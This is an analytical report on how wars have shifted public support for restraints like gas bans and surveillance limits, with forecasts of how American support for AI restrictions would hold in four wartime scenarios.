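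When people have no retaliation to fear, their restraint may depend on how they want others to see them. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* describes soldiers being told to treat prisoners humanely "because that's what makes us different". This is a looser form of reciprocity, in which a country behaves well to be recognised as civilised. Roosevelt appealed to something similar when he said that civilised mankind had outlawed gas.

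*The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, by Chilton, reports a survey experiment that found qualified support for the idea that public opinion pushes democracies to obey the laws of war when people expect the enemy to obey them too. This kind of reciprocity does little to protect limits on surveillance or Anthropic's conditions on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Citizens cannot respond to a wiretap by wiretapping the government, and the NSA hid its programme from them for years. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

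### Party leaders and events

Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT, argues that public opinion during a war depends much more on party leaders' positions than on events in the war. Good Authority's *Public Opinion Dynamics during Wartime* summarises his comparison of the Second World War with the Iraq War. After Pearl Harbor, leaders of both parties supported the war, and the public kept supporting it through heavy losses. Leaders were divided over Iraq, and voters split along the same lines. Most people knew too little about either war to weigh its costs against its benefits.

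One wartime survey asked whether the United States should make peace if Hitler offered to give up all the land he had conquered. About 78% of people who voted for Roosevelt in 1944 and 73% of those who voted for his Republican opponent wanted to fight on until the German army was completely defeated, according to Mystery Pollster (2006), a polling blog. Berinsky, in *In Time of War*, adds that even Pearl Harbor did not change opinion much, because support for intervention had already risen as politicians argued about the fighting abroad.

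The theory explains the 2026 polls well. Republicans and Democrats agreed that humans should control lethal force, but they took opposite sides over Anthropic after Trump attacked it. The boat strikes in the Caribbean divided the parties in the same way.

The theory explains less about civil liberties. Leaders of both parties mostly defended the new security measures through 2002, yet Americans became much less willing that year to see basic liberties violated. In July 2014, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, opinion also split by party without any signal from political leaders. The Senate unanimously blamed Hamas and leading Democrats defended Israel, but in a Gallup poll 47% of Democrats called Israel's actions unjustified and 31% called them justified, while 65% of Republicans called them justified. Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign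 Policy*, use this split to argue that people may lack information but still have principles.

In five survey experiments, Kertzer and Zeitzoff found that respondents were influenced at least as much by the views of ordinary people like themselves as by those of politicians. Respondents' existing attitudes to the use of force and to America's role in the world mattered more than either, according to Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*. Foreign leaders can also influence opinion. Research described by Good Authority found that many Democrats opposed the invasion of Iraq even though few American politicians spoke against it, apparently because the news reported foreign leaders' objections.

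*Reality Asserts Itself* (Baum and Groeling 2010) reconciles much of this evidence. Early in a conflict, leaders know far more than the public and can shape how people see it, but that power shrinks as people learn more from events. A restraint is therefore most at risk from its own government in the first months. Congress passed the Patriot Act in the first months after the September 11 attacks, when support for giving up liberties was highest.

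### Clear rules and useful weapons

A clear rule is easier to defend because everyone can see when somebody breaks it. A ban on all gas leaves less to argue about than a ban on excessive gas. But negotiators can draw a clear line in the wrong place, and governments can still break or abandon a clear rule. The Hague declaration left room for Germany's gas cylinders at Ypres, and within eighteen months Germany, Britain and France were all firing the gas shells it did forbid, as Morrow recounts. The submarine protocol and the mine treaty were as clear as any rule in the table, and governments broke or left both.

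In Morrow's data, when both sides had ratified a treaty, they retaliated about as strongly against disputed violations as against obvious ones. This is a weak test, because only ten such violations were in serious legal dispute. Clarity seems to have more effect on whether a government has to break a rule openly. Finland had to announce that it was leaving the mine ban treaty and hold a vote before it could lay mines. U.S. presidents renewed the ban on assassination without defining the term, so officials could say that killing an enemy in wartime did not count.

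Low military usefulness explains more of the cases than the clarity of the rule does. Submarines, mines and drones were very useful to armed forces, and the restraints on them broke or weakened. Gas offered the United States a modest advantage in 1945, and the restraint on it held. Wrage shows that the rule against bombing civilians limited air forces much more in some decades than in others. In August 1941 a report prepared for Churchill found that only one in three of the bombers that attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. Crews could still hit a city when they could not hit a factory. By the 1990s guided bombs could strike a single floor of a building, and American commanders spared civilians far more carefully, even without a threat of retaliation.

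One problem with this explanation is that armies themselves decide what is useful. Finland's military said for years that it did not need mines, then said that it did. Gas was of limited use in 1945 partly because armies had neglected it, and Marshall still thought it useful. These cases cannot separate a weapon's real value from the habits of the officers who judge it.

The cases give little support to the idea that a norm is stronger if it forms before armies start using a technology. Governments banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had made one, and broke the ban within sixteen years. The stronger norms against gas and the atomic bomb formed after people had seen what the weapons did. Experience of a weapon does not guarantee a lasting norm, however. The submarine rule also followed a war full of submarine attacks, and it did not last. Still, it is hard to limit a technology once a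 government depends on it. The NSA had been collecting phone records for years before Congress stopped it, and the Pentagon was already using Claude when it demanded an end to the conditions.

### Danger, losses and trust

Being close to the threat seems to affect governments more than voters. All five countries that left the mine ban border Russia, but so does Norway, which stayed. Among the public the pattern is weak or reversed. During the Blitz, inner Londoners were less keen on bombing German civilians than people in the rural north were. Finns rated an autonomous defence system lower than most other nationalities in the nine-country survey did.

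Casualties have a clearer effect. Countries complied less in wars with more battle deaths relative to their population, according to IILJ, although this effect was smaller than those of reciprocity and the subject of the rule. In the imagined war with Iran, support for a nuclear strike also rose with the number of American soldiers at risk. Real wars have changed opinion less, as the polls on Korea and Okinawa showed. Restraints can also fall without casualties, as when Finland left the mine treaty.

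Davis's repeated interviews after 9/11 showed that trust in the government helps explain how much new power the public will allow it. In two experiments in Jost's *Armies and Influence* (2023), Americans deferred most to leaders with experience in institutions they trusted, even on matters outside those institutions' expertise. A president who has lost the public's trust can therefore still draw on its trust in the military by having a general make the case for new powers.

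Trust does not explain whether the restraint itself survives. Few Americans trusted Trump to use force wisely in early 2026, yet the boat strikes and the blacklisting went ahead. No one can say how much trust contributed to support for limits falling sharply after 9/11 but not in the first weeks of the war with Iran. In 2001 the United States had been attacked at home, its parties were united, and trust had doubled within weeks. None of this was true in 2026, and any of these differences could explain why support changed so differently.

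### The cases people forget

With nine explanations and seven cases, it is easy to find a pattern by accident. Suppose none of the explanations had anything to do with the outcome, and each had an even chance of matching any given case. Any one explanation would then have about a 6% chance of matching at least six cases, but the chance that at least one of the nine would do so is about 44%.

The choice of cases makes this worse. Historians and pollsters pay attention when a restraint breaks or nearly breaks, so lists of famous cases include too few quiet successes. One such success is the United States' restraint in prosecuting speech during the Second World War. The government prosecuted thousands of people under the Espionage Act between 1917 and 1919, but indicted only dozens in the Second World War, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *World War II*. Roosevelt had often pressed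 his attorney general, Francis Biddle, to "indict the seditionists", but Biddle was strongly committed to civil liberties. The restraint on prosecuting speech largely held, but the same government interned Japanese Americans, and only that collapse of restraint is famous.

Morrow's data are the best available check, because they include wars that few people remember. In 73% of the cases with evidence, countries broke the rules rarely or not at all, a better record than the seven cases suggest. But the data overstate restraint in some ways. When specialist studies mentioned no use of gas, Morrow's team recorded full compliance, even for armies that had no gas, because it assumed they could have made some. Atrocities in obscure wars also often go unrecorded. The data also cover only wars between states, as Chilton points out, so they leave out al-Qaeda, the drug cartels and all the limits that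 governments place on themselves at home.

Even so, the wider data support two conclusions from the seven cases. Restraints last longer when a few senior people control the technology, and they are weakest when nobody expects the other side to follow them. The evidence that military usefulness matters is thinner, because Morrow did not measure it.

### When public support protected a restraint

No government in these cases kept a restraint only because voters wanted it to. Public support helped when officials could not break the restraint unnoticed and when somebody with the power to refuse also wanted to keep it. Both were true of poison gas in 1945. Using it would have meant breaking a president's public promise, Marshall's staff thought they would need a campaign to persuade voters, and Admiral Leahy objected from inside the White House. Both were also true in 2015, when an expiry date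 forced Congress to vote publicly on the phone records programme after an appeals court had ruled against it.

NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 shows how strong public pressure can be when people are watching. Military lawyers checked each proposed target. According to Wrage, the American commander, General Wesley Clark, thought television was the only place he could lose the war in a day. The bombing killed one civilian in its first week. Sparing civilians was also easy for NATO because its own cities were safe and its bombs were accurate, so NATO had little reason to resist public pressure.

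Public support made no difference when people did not know what their government was doing, as with the NSA's secret programme and the British raids on German cities. It made very little difference when officials could change the rules without asking anyone, as presidents did with drone strikes. It also did not help the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, which few voters had thought about.

Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys taken between 2004 and 2024, covering 4,852 foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the American public. The professionals consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. If officials misread opinion on weapons and surveillance as badly, some will break a restraint because they wrongly think voters do not care,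 and others will keep one because they fear a backlash that would not happen.

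## How well support for AI restrictions would hold in a war

War would put more pressure on some AI restrictions than on others. Requiring a person to approve each killing can slow an army in battle, but requiring a company to test a chatbot before release does not directly hinder it. A forecast therefore needs to estimate current support and a plausible wartime shift separately for each kind of restriction: human approval of lethal force, bans on mass surveillance at home, a company's right to refuse military uses of its AI, safety rules for civilian models, and limits or treaties on AI development.

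### Support in late 2026

The best figures still come from the February and March 2026 polls on the Anthropic dispute, which found that 73% favored human approval for lethal force, 62% opposed constant AI tracking of citizens and 53% favored letting companies restrict military uses. Support for limits on surveillance was slightly lower than opposition to constant tracking. In ARI's March survey, 57% supported limits on the government's AI surveillance tools and 26% opposed them.

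Safety rules for civilian AI are more popular. At the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University reported that 86% of respondents would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% would not. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* found 89% support in June for independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% for letting the federal government block a risky system. Verasight seems not to have let people say they were unsure, which raises support figures like these.

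Support for AI restrictions also depends on how the question is worded. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), published by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, tested eight versions of the oversight question on the same 1,007 likely voters in June. Support was 59% for federal national-security testing of the most capable models and 78% for mandatory standards when the only alternative was no regulation. That 19-point gap is almost as large as the fall in opposition to gas in the last year of the Pacific war.

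Most Americans also want AI to develop more slowly. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing too fast, about a quarter said the pace was right and 8% said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). When Quinnipiac gave people four options for what American companies should do, 47% chose to slow down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. A September CBS News poll also found that people wanted AI slowed but not stopped.

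Support for a halt depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

Support for international rules is more modest. The institute found 55% in favour of coordinating AI standards with other countries and 26% against. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and asked them to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 points more often than those that put innovation first, a preference about as strong for warfare as for policing and the workplace. Overall, they also leaned towards international rules, most of all for military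 AI. But Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. International rules therefore had the least support in the two countries whose governments would matter most to a treaty on AI development.

All the autumn figures come from a country at war, because the war with Iran had begun in February. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, up six points since December 2025. Warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news that autumn and could account for the rise, so it doesn't show that the war increased support, but it does make a large wartime fall unlikely.

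The other comparison cannot show whether opinion moved, because the two polls offered different answer options. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found 63% giving that answer in the week before the war, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64% seven months later. But 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, compared with almost nobody in the AP-NORC results. Among people with a view, the share saying "too fast" was 75% in February and 65% in September, and the different options probably explain most of that gap.

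### Whether a race with China lowers support

Politicians who oppose AI regulation often say it would hand the lead to China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces this argument in the United States and China, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to win through innovation and not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has objected to slowing AI for the same reason. A war would make the argument more forceful.

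GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, published the main experiment on this question in 2019. All participants first read that analysts thought an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first quoted a security official who wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, only the Musk article changed answers noticeably, by lowering support for investment in military AI.

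That result is weaker evidence against the race argument than it seems. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment cannot show what people would have thought without reading about one. It also measured support for military spending and for cooperation with China, not for safety rules. Answers to those two questions were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many people evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Similarly, *AI on the Battlefield?* later found that news of foreign weapons raised support for building them without reducing support for global limits.

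Polls that make people choose between managing AI's risks and staying ahead of China give mixed results. In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of the 2,702 voters Change Research surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter rules even if China took the lead. More Republicans agreed than disagreed. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar result from a poll that a campaign group of artists and writers commissioned.

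The Politico Poll of September 2026 found much less agreement. Although 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant potentially falling behind (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). The most likely reason is that the polls asked people to give up different things. Fox asked about a "careful" approach, which need not mean losing the race. Change Research mentioned the lead but offered rules in return, which sound like a smaller sacrifice than deliberately going slower. A conservative group, America's New Majority Project, had concluded from its 2024 poll that the prospect of Chinese leadership weakens support for restrictions, though even then only a minority wanted rapid development.

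RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly shared the White House's view of AI as a competition for dominance. In June 2026, 43% of Americans called U.S. leadership in AI extremely or very important, but 36% thought China was ahead and only 12% thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Warnings about losing the lead may not alarm people who think the United States has already lost it.

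Leadership mattered more to Republicans (54%) than to Democrats (34%), and more to people aged 65 and over (56%) than to those under 30 (26%). Older people were also the slowest to return to their earlier views on civil liberties after 9/11, so a wartime shift on AI would probably be largest and last longest among them.

The race argument has therefore had its clearest effect on views about weapons, as in Gallup's poll. On civilian rules, majorities for safety hold up until respondents are told that the country may fall behind, and then those majorities can disappear. No randomised experiment seems to have measured the effect on civilian rules, which matters most for a forecast.

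### A worked example

Three earlier shifts in public opinion can serve as a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to a future one to give a starting point for a forecast. British disapproval of bombing German civilians fell by 8 or 9 percentage points in the six months to April 1941. Opposition to American AI weapons fell by 16 points when Vigers and Lall's respondents imagined that other nations had built them first. American opposition to using gas fell by 21 points in the nine months to June 1945, according to the National WWII Museum's figures.

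In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, 74% of Americans supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. A drop of 8 points would leave support at 66%, a drop of 16 at 58%, and a drop of 21 at 53%, so the treaty would keep majority support in each case.

Simple subtraction ignores the different starting levels. The British shift was about 17% of those who had disapproved, the gas shift was 28%, and Gallup's 16 points were a third of the 48% who had opposed the weapons. If the same fractions of the treaty's supporters changed their minds, support would fall to 61%, 53% or 49% respectively. The two methods give a range of 49% to 66%, so a majority would probably still support the treaty, but might not.

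The largest shift in the seven cases followed 9/11. The share who thought people would *not* have to give up liberties fell by 29 points, from 68% to 39% of those with a view. The same fall would leave support for the treaty at 45%. But the 9/11 question asked what people expected to happen, and their answers about what they wanted would probably have shifted less.

Several differences between the questions make all these numbers rough, and most suggest that they overstate the fall:

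- Supporters of the treaty had already heard the wartime case against it. The survey gave them the argument that limits could hand enemies the upper hand, and 74% still said yes.
- A treaty binds the enemy too. The three past shifts concerned things a country would do, or refrain from doing, by itself.
- The wording changed between the British polls and between the first and last gas polls, which could explain much of the gas shift.
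- Gallup's 16-point shift came from one added sentence, in a survey where nobody had died.
- These shifts are well known because they were large. Support for human control fell by six points at most in the first days of the war with Iran.

However, opposition to gas fell even though no president had argued for using it. If a president spent months telling voters that an AI treaty was getting soldiers killed, support for the treaty could fall further than opposition to gas did.

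### Four kinds of war

The ranges below are estimates, not poll results, and no pollster has published a similar forecast. Each starts from the latest poll figure and applies a shift from the reference class, adjusted for the burdens that war would place on people. It estimates how Americans would answer the same poll question when support is furthest from today's level during the war's first year. The ranges are meant to contain the true number about two times in three.

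| Restriction | Latest poll | Distant, disputed war | Attack on the homeland | Great-power crisis in which the rival uses AI | Wartime disaster caused by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of lethal force | 73% | 67–79% | 52–65% | 49–65% | 76–85% |
| Treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 74% | 68–80% | 53–66% | 53–66% | 77–86% |
| Ban on AI mass surveillance at home | 62% | 56–68% | 33–54% | 46–62% | 62–68% |
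| Company's right to restrict military uses | 53% | 47–59% | 24–45% | 32–45% | 56–65% |
| Independent safety standards for AI companies | 86% | 80–92% | 75–82% | 65–78% | 87–93% |
| Slowing or stopping AI development | 77% | 71–83% | 56–69% | 40–55% | 80–89% |

In a distant, disputed war, support for AI restrictions would shift by an estimated six points at most in either direction, judging by the war with Iran. Six points is the gap between the February and March polls on human control, and also the rise that Navigator Research found over the year. People who dislike a war have little reason to give up limits on AI for its sake. Support for a company's right to refuse is the most vulnerable, because only a bare majority backs it to begin with and the parties divided over it as soon as Trump attacked Anthropic.

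**An attack on the homeland.** The default estimate is that support falls by 8 to 21 points, the range from the worked example. For surveillance and company refusals, the lower end of the support estimate uses the 29-point shift after 9/11 instead, because both restrictions limit what the government may do to find attackers. Opposition to mass surveillance would probably fall below a majority for a time. The fall could be smaller because Americans were protective of their own phones and mail even in the week of 9/11, and few now trust the government not to abuse AI surveillance. But trust in government was also low before 9/11, and it doubled within weeks.

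Support for a company's refusal would probably drop the most, to well under half. That support seems to come more from distrust of the government than from liking the companies. Only 24% of Americans have some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University. After an attack, few people would defend a chief executive who withheld software from those hunting the attackers.

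Support for safety standards for civilian AI would probably fall by 4 to 11 points, only about half as much as support for the other restrictions, because relaxing these standards would do little to catch terrorists. An attack could increase demand for some rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, more Republicans than Democrats supported export controls for AI (72% to 61%), cybersecurity requirements for developers (71% to 65%) and national-security tests (65% to 56%). A government could keep much of the public's support for safety testing by presenting it as security testing, although that label drew the lowest support of the eight versions.

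**A great-power crisis.** Suppose China and the United States come close to war over Taiwan, and news reports show Chinese AI choosing targets or running cyberattacks. This is a much stronger form of the condition in Gallup's question. The requirement that a human approve lethal force would lose between 8 percentage points of support and a third of its supporters. The larger loss would occur if officers said that waiting for a human meant losing the battle, because the rule would then appear to get Americans killed.

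Support for slowing AI development would fall most. Respondents to the Politico Poll were already split when slowing might mean falling behind, and in this crisis any discussion of a slowdown would raise that risk. The estimate therefore starts from about half instead of 77%. Support for safety standards would fall by 8 to 21 points because opponents could say the standards delay systems the country needs, but it starts high enough that a majority would remain in favor.

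Support for the treaty on autonomous weapons is harder to judge, because a rival's use of the weapons gives people a reason to want them and a reason to want them banned. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that some conservative men worried that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and that most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Message tests use small, unrepresentative groups, but this attitude would sustain support for a treaty while support for unilateral limits fell. That attitude depends on believing that the rival would comply. Lawfare reports that Trump's visit to China in May 2026 produced an agreement to cooperate on AI guardrails, though it is unclear how that would work. A crisis would probably end such cooperation and much of people's belief that the rival would comply.

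Jungherr and colleagues note that people's views of the international order, unlike their general attitude to force, can shift with wars and crises. If people stop believing in international rules, they may also stop caring about one that restricts AI.

**A wartime disaster caused by AI** would raise support for restrictions by an estimated 3 to 12 points. For example, an autonomous weapon might kill hundreds of civilians or American soldiers, or an AI system might misread a signal and start an exchange of fire. The rise would be smaller where support is already very high or where the rule has little to do with the disaster, as with limits on surveillance. The only comparable shift in these cases followed Snowden's disclosures, when the share saying that anti-terrorism policy had gone too far was 15 points higher than in 2010. Lundgren and Tallberg make a similar comparison with nuclear power,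 where dramatic events have shifted opinion on regulation.

Such a disaster might not strengthen restrictions. Quinnipiac found that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%), so many would blame the commander or the enemy instead of the technology. If the enemy's system did the killing, the public might want its own country to have a better one. Outrage over Germany's chlorine attack at Ypres in 1915 helped Britain justify using gas five months later. If the disaster occurred during a great-power crisis, the pressures from both would act at once, so the estimates for that crisis would be the better guide.

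### How long recovery takes, and whether the rules change first

In the cases with repeated polls, half of the shift in public opinion faded in under nine months after the failed airliner bombing of 2009. After 9/11, this took between 11 months and about four and a half years, depending on the question. After Snowden's disclosures, it took about nine months, if the decline was steady.

Governments move faster than that when they want to. The Patriot Act took 45 days, and Finland decided in less than three months to leave the mine ban. So once a shock has moved opinion, the chance that the rules change before opinion recovers is about the same as the chance that the government wants to change them.

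In five of the cases, a real shock came before any decision about a restraint. Governments broke, loosened, bypassed or withdrew from the restraint in four of them (city bombing, surveillance, assassination and landmines), and only the restraint on gas in the Pacific survived. The list leaves out restraints that held quietly, so the estimates below use this 80% rate as a rough middle value for an attack and go lower for a war that threatens the country less. A change means that Congress, the president or the Pentagon loosens at least one restriction of the kinds in the table, or drops one that was about to take effect. For the disaster, it means that they tighten one.

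| War | Estimated time for half the shift to fade | Estimated chance that the rules change first |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, disputed war | Under a year, if opinion moves at all | 25–40% |
| Attack on the homeland | 1 to 4½ years | 75–90% |
| Great-power crisis | 1 to 3 years after the crisis ends | 65–85% |
| AI disaster in wartime | 6 to 12 months | 25–40% (tightening) |

Support for AI restrictions could take longest to recover after an attack on the homeland, as opinion did on one survey question after 9/11. Recovery would probably be quicker if police caught the attackers at once, as they did after the Oklahoma City bombing. After a great-power crisis, the rival would still have its weapons, so support is unlikely to recover within a year.

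Some restrictions would be easier to remove in a war than others. The Pentagon writes its own policy on human approval, so a defence secretary could change it quickly. Conditions set by companies last only as long as their contracts. There is less civilian safety testing to repeal, so a war would be more likely to stall a testing law than to undo one. In June 2026, according to the AI Policy Institute, the proposals before Congress still differed on whether companies would have to submit their most capable models for review or could do so voluntarily.

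A disaster is less likely to change the rules than an attack or a great-power crisis, because lasting new limits need legislation, which is slow. The phone records reform passed two years after Snowden's disclosures, when public opinion had already shifted back. A president could tighten military rules immediately, as Obama did with drones in 2013, but the next president could drop them.

### What would change the estimates

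| War | Raises the estimate of support | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, disputed war | A pollster repeats the March 2026 questions word for word and finds them within three points | The same questions show a fall of more than six points, or voters who back the war have moved much further than the rest |
| Attack on the homeland | Opposition leaders criticise new powers within the first weeks; police quickly catch the attackers | Trust in government doubles, as in 2001; investigators say AI surveillance would have stopped the attack |
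| Great-power crisis | The US–China cooperation on guardrails survives; the rival accepts inspections | Rival AI weapons visibly win battles; generals say human approval is losing them |
| AI disaster in wartime | The military admits the cause; people see footage of the victims | The enemy's AI did it; the government keeps the cause secret |

The chance of a rule change would fall if Congress wrote the requirement for human approval into law, since a defence secretary could no longer drop it alone, or if an emergency law came with an expiry date. It would rise if a final court ruling confirmed that the Pentagon may blacklist a company for refusing its terms, because other companies would then be likely to give in before a war began.

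Researchers could narrow the widest ranges before any war starts by running a survey experiment. They could ask half the respondents whether they support independent safety standards, and ask the rest the same question after a sentence saying that China is developing AI faster without such rules. If support is around 75%, about 800 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point effect. A third group could read a scenario in which Chinese AI weapons sink an American ship, to test whether an attack changes opinion more than an AI race does. Adding this group would cost no more than many of the polls on the Anthropic dispute.
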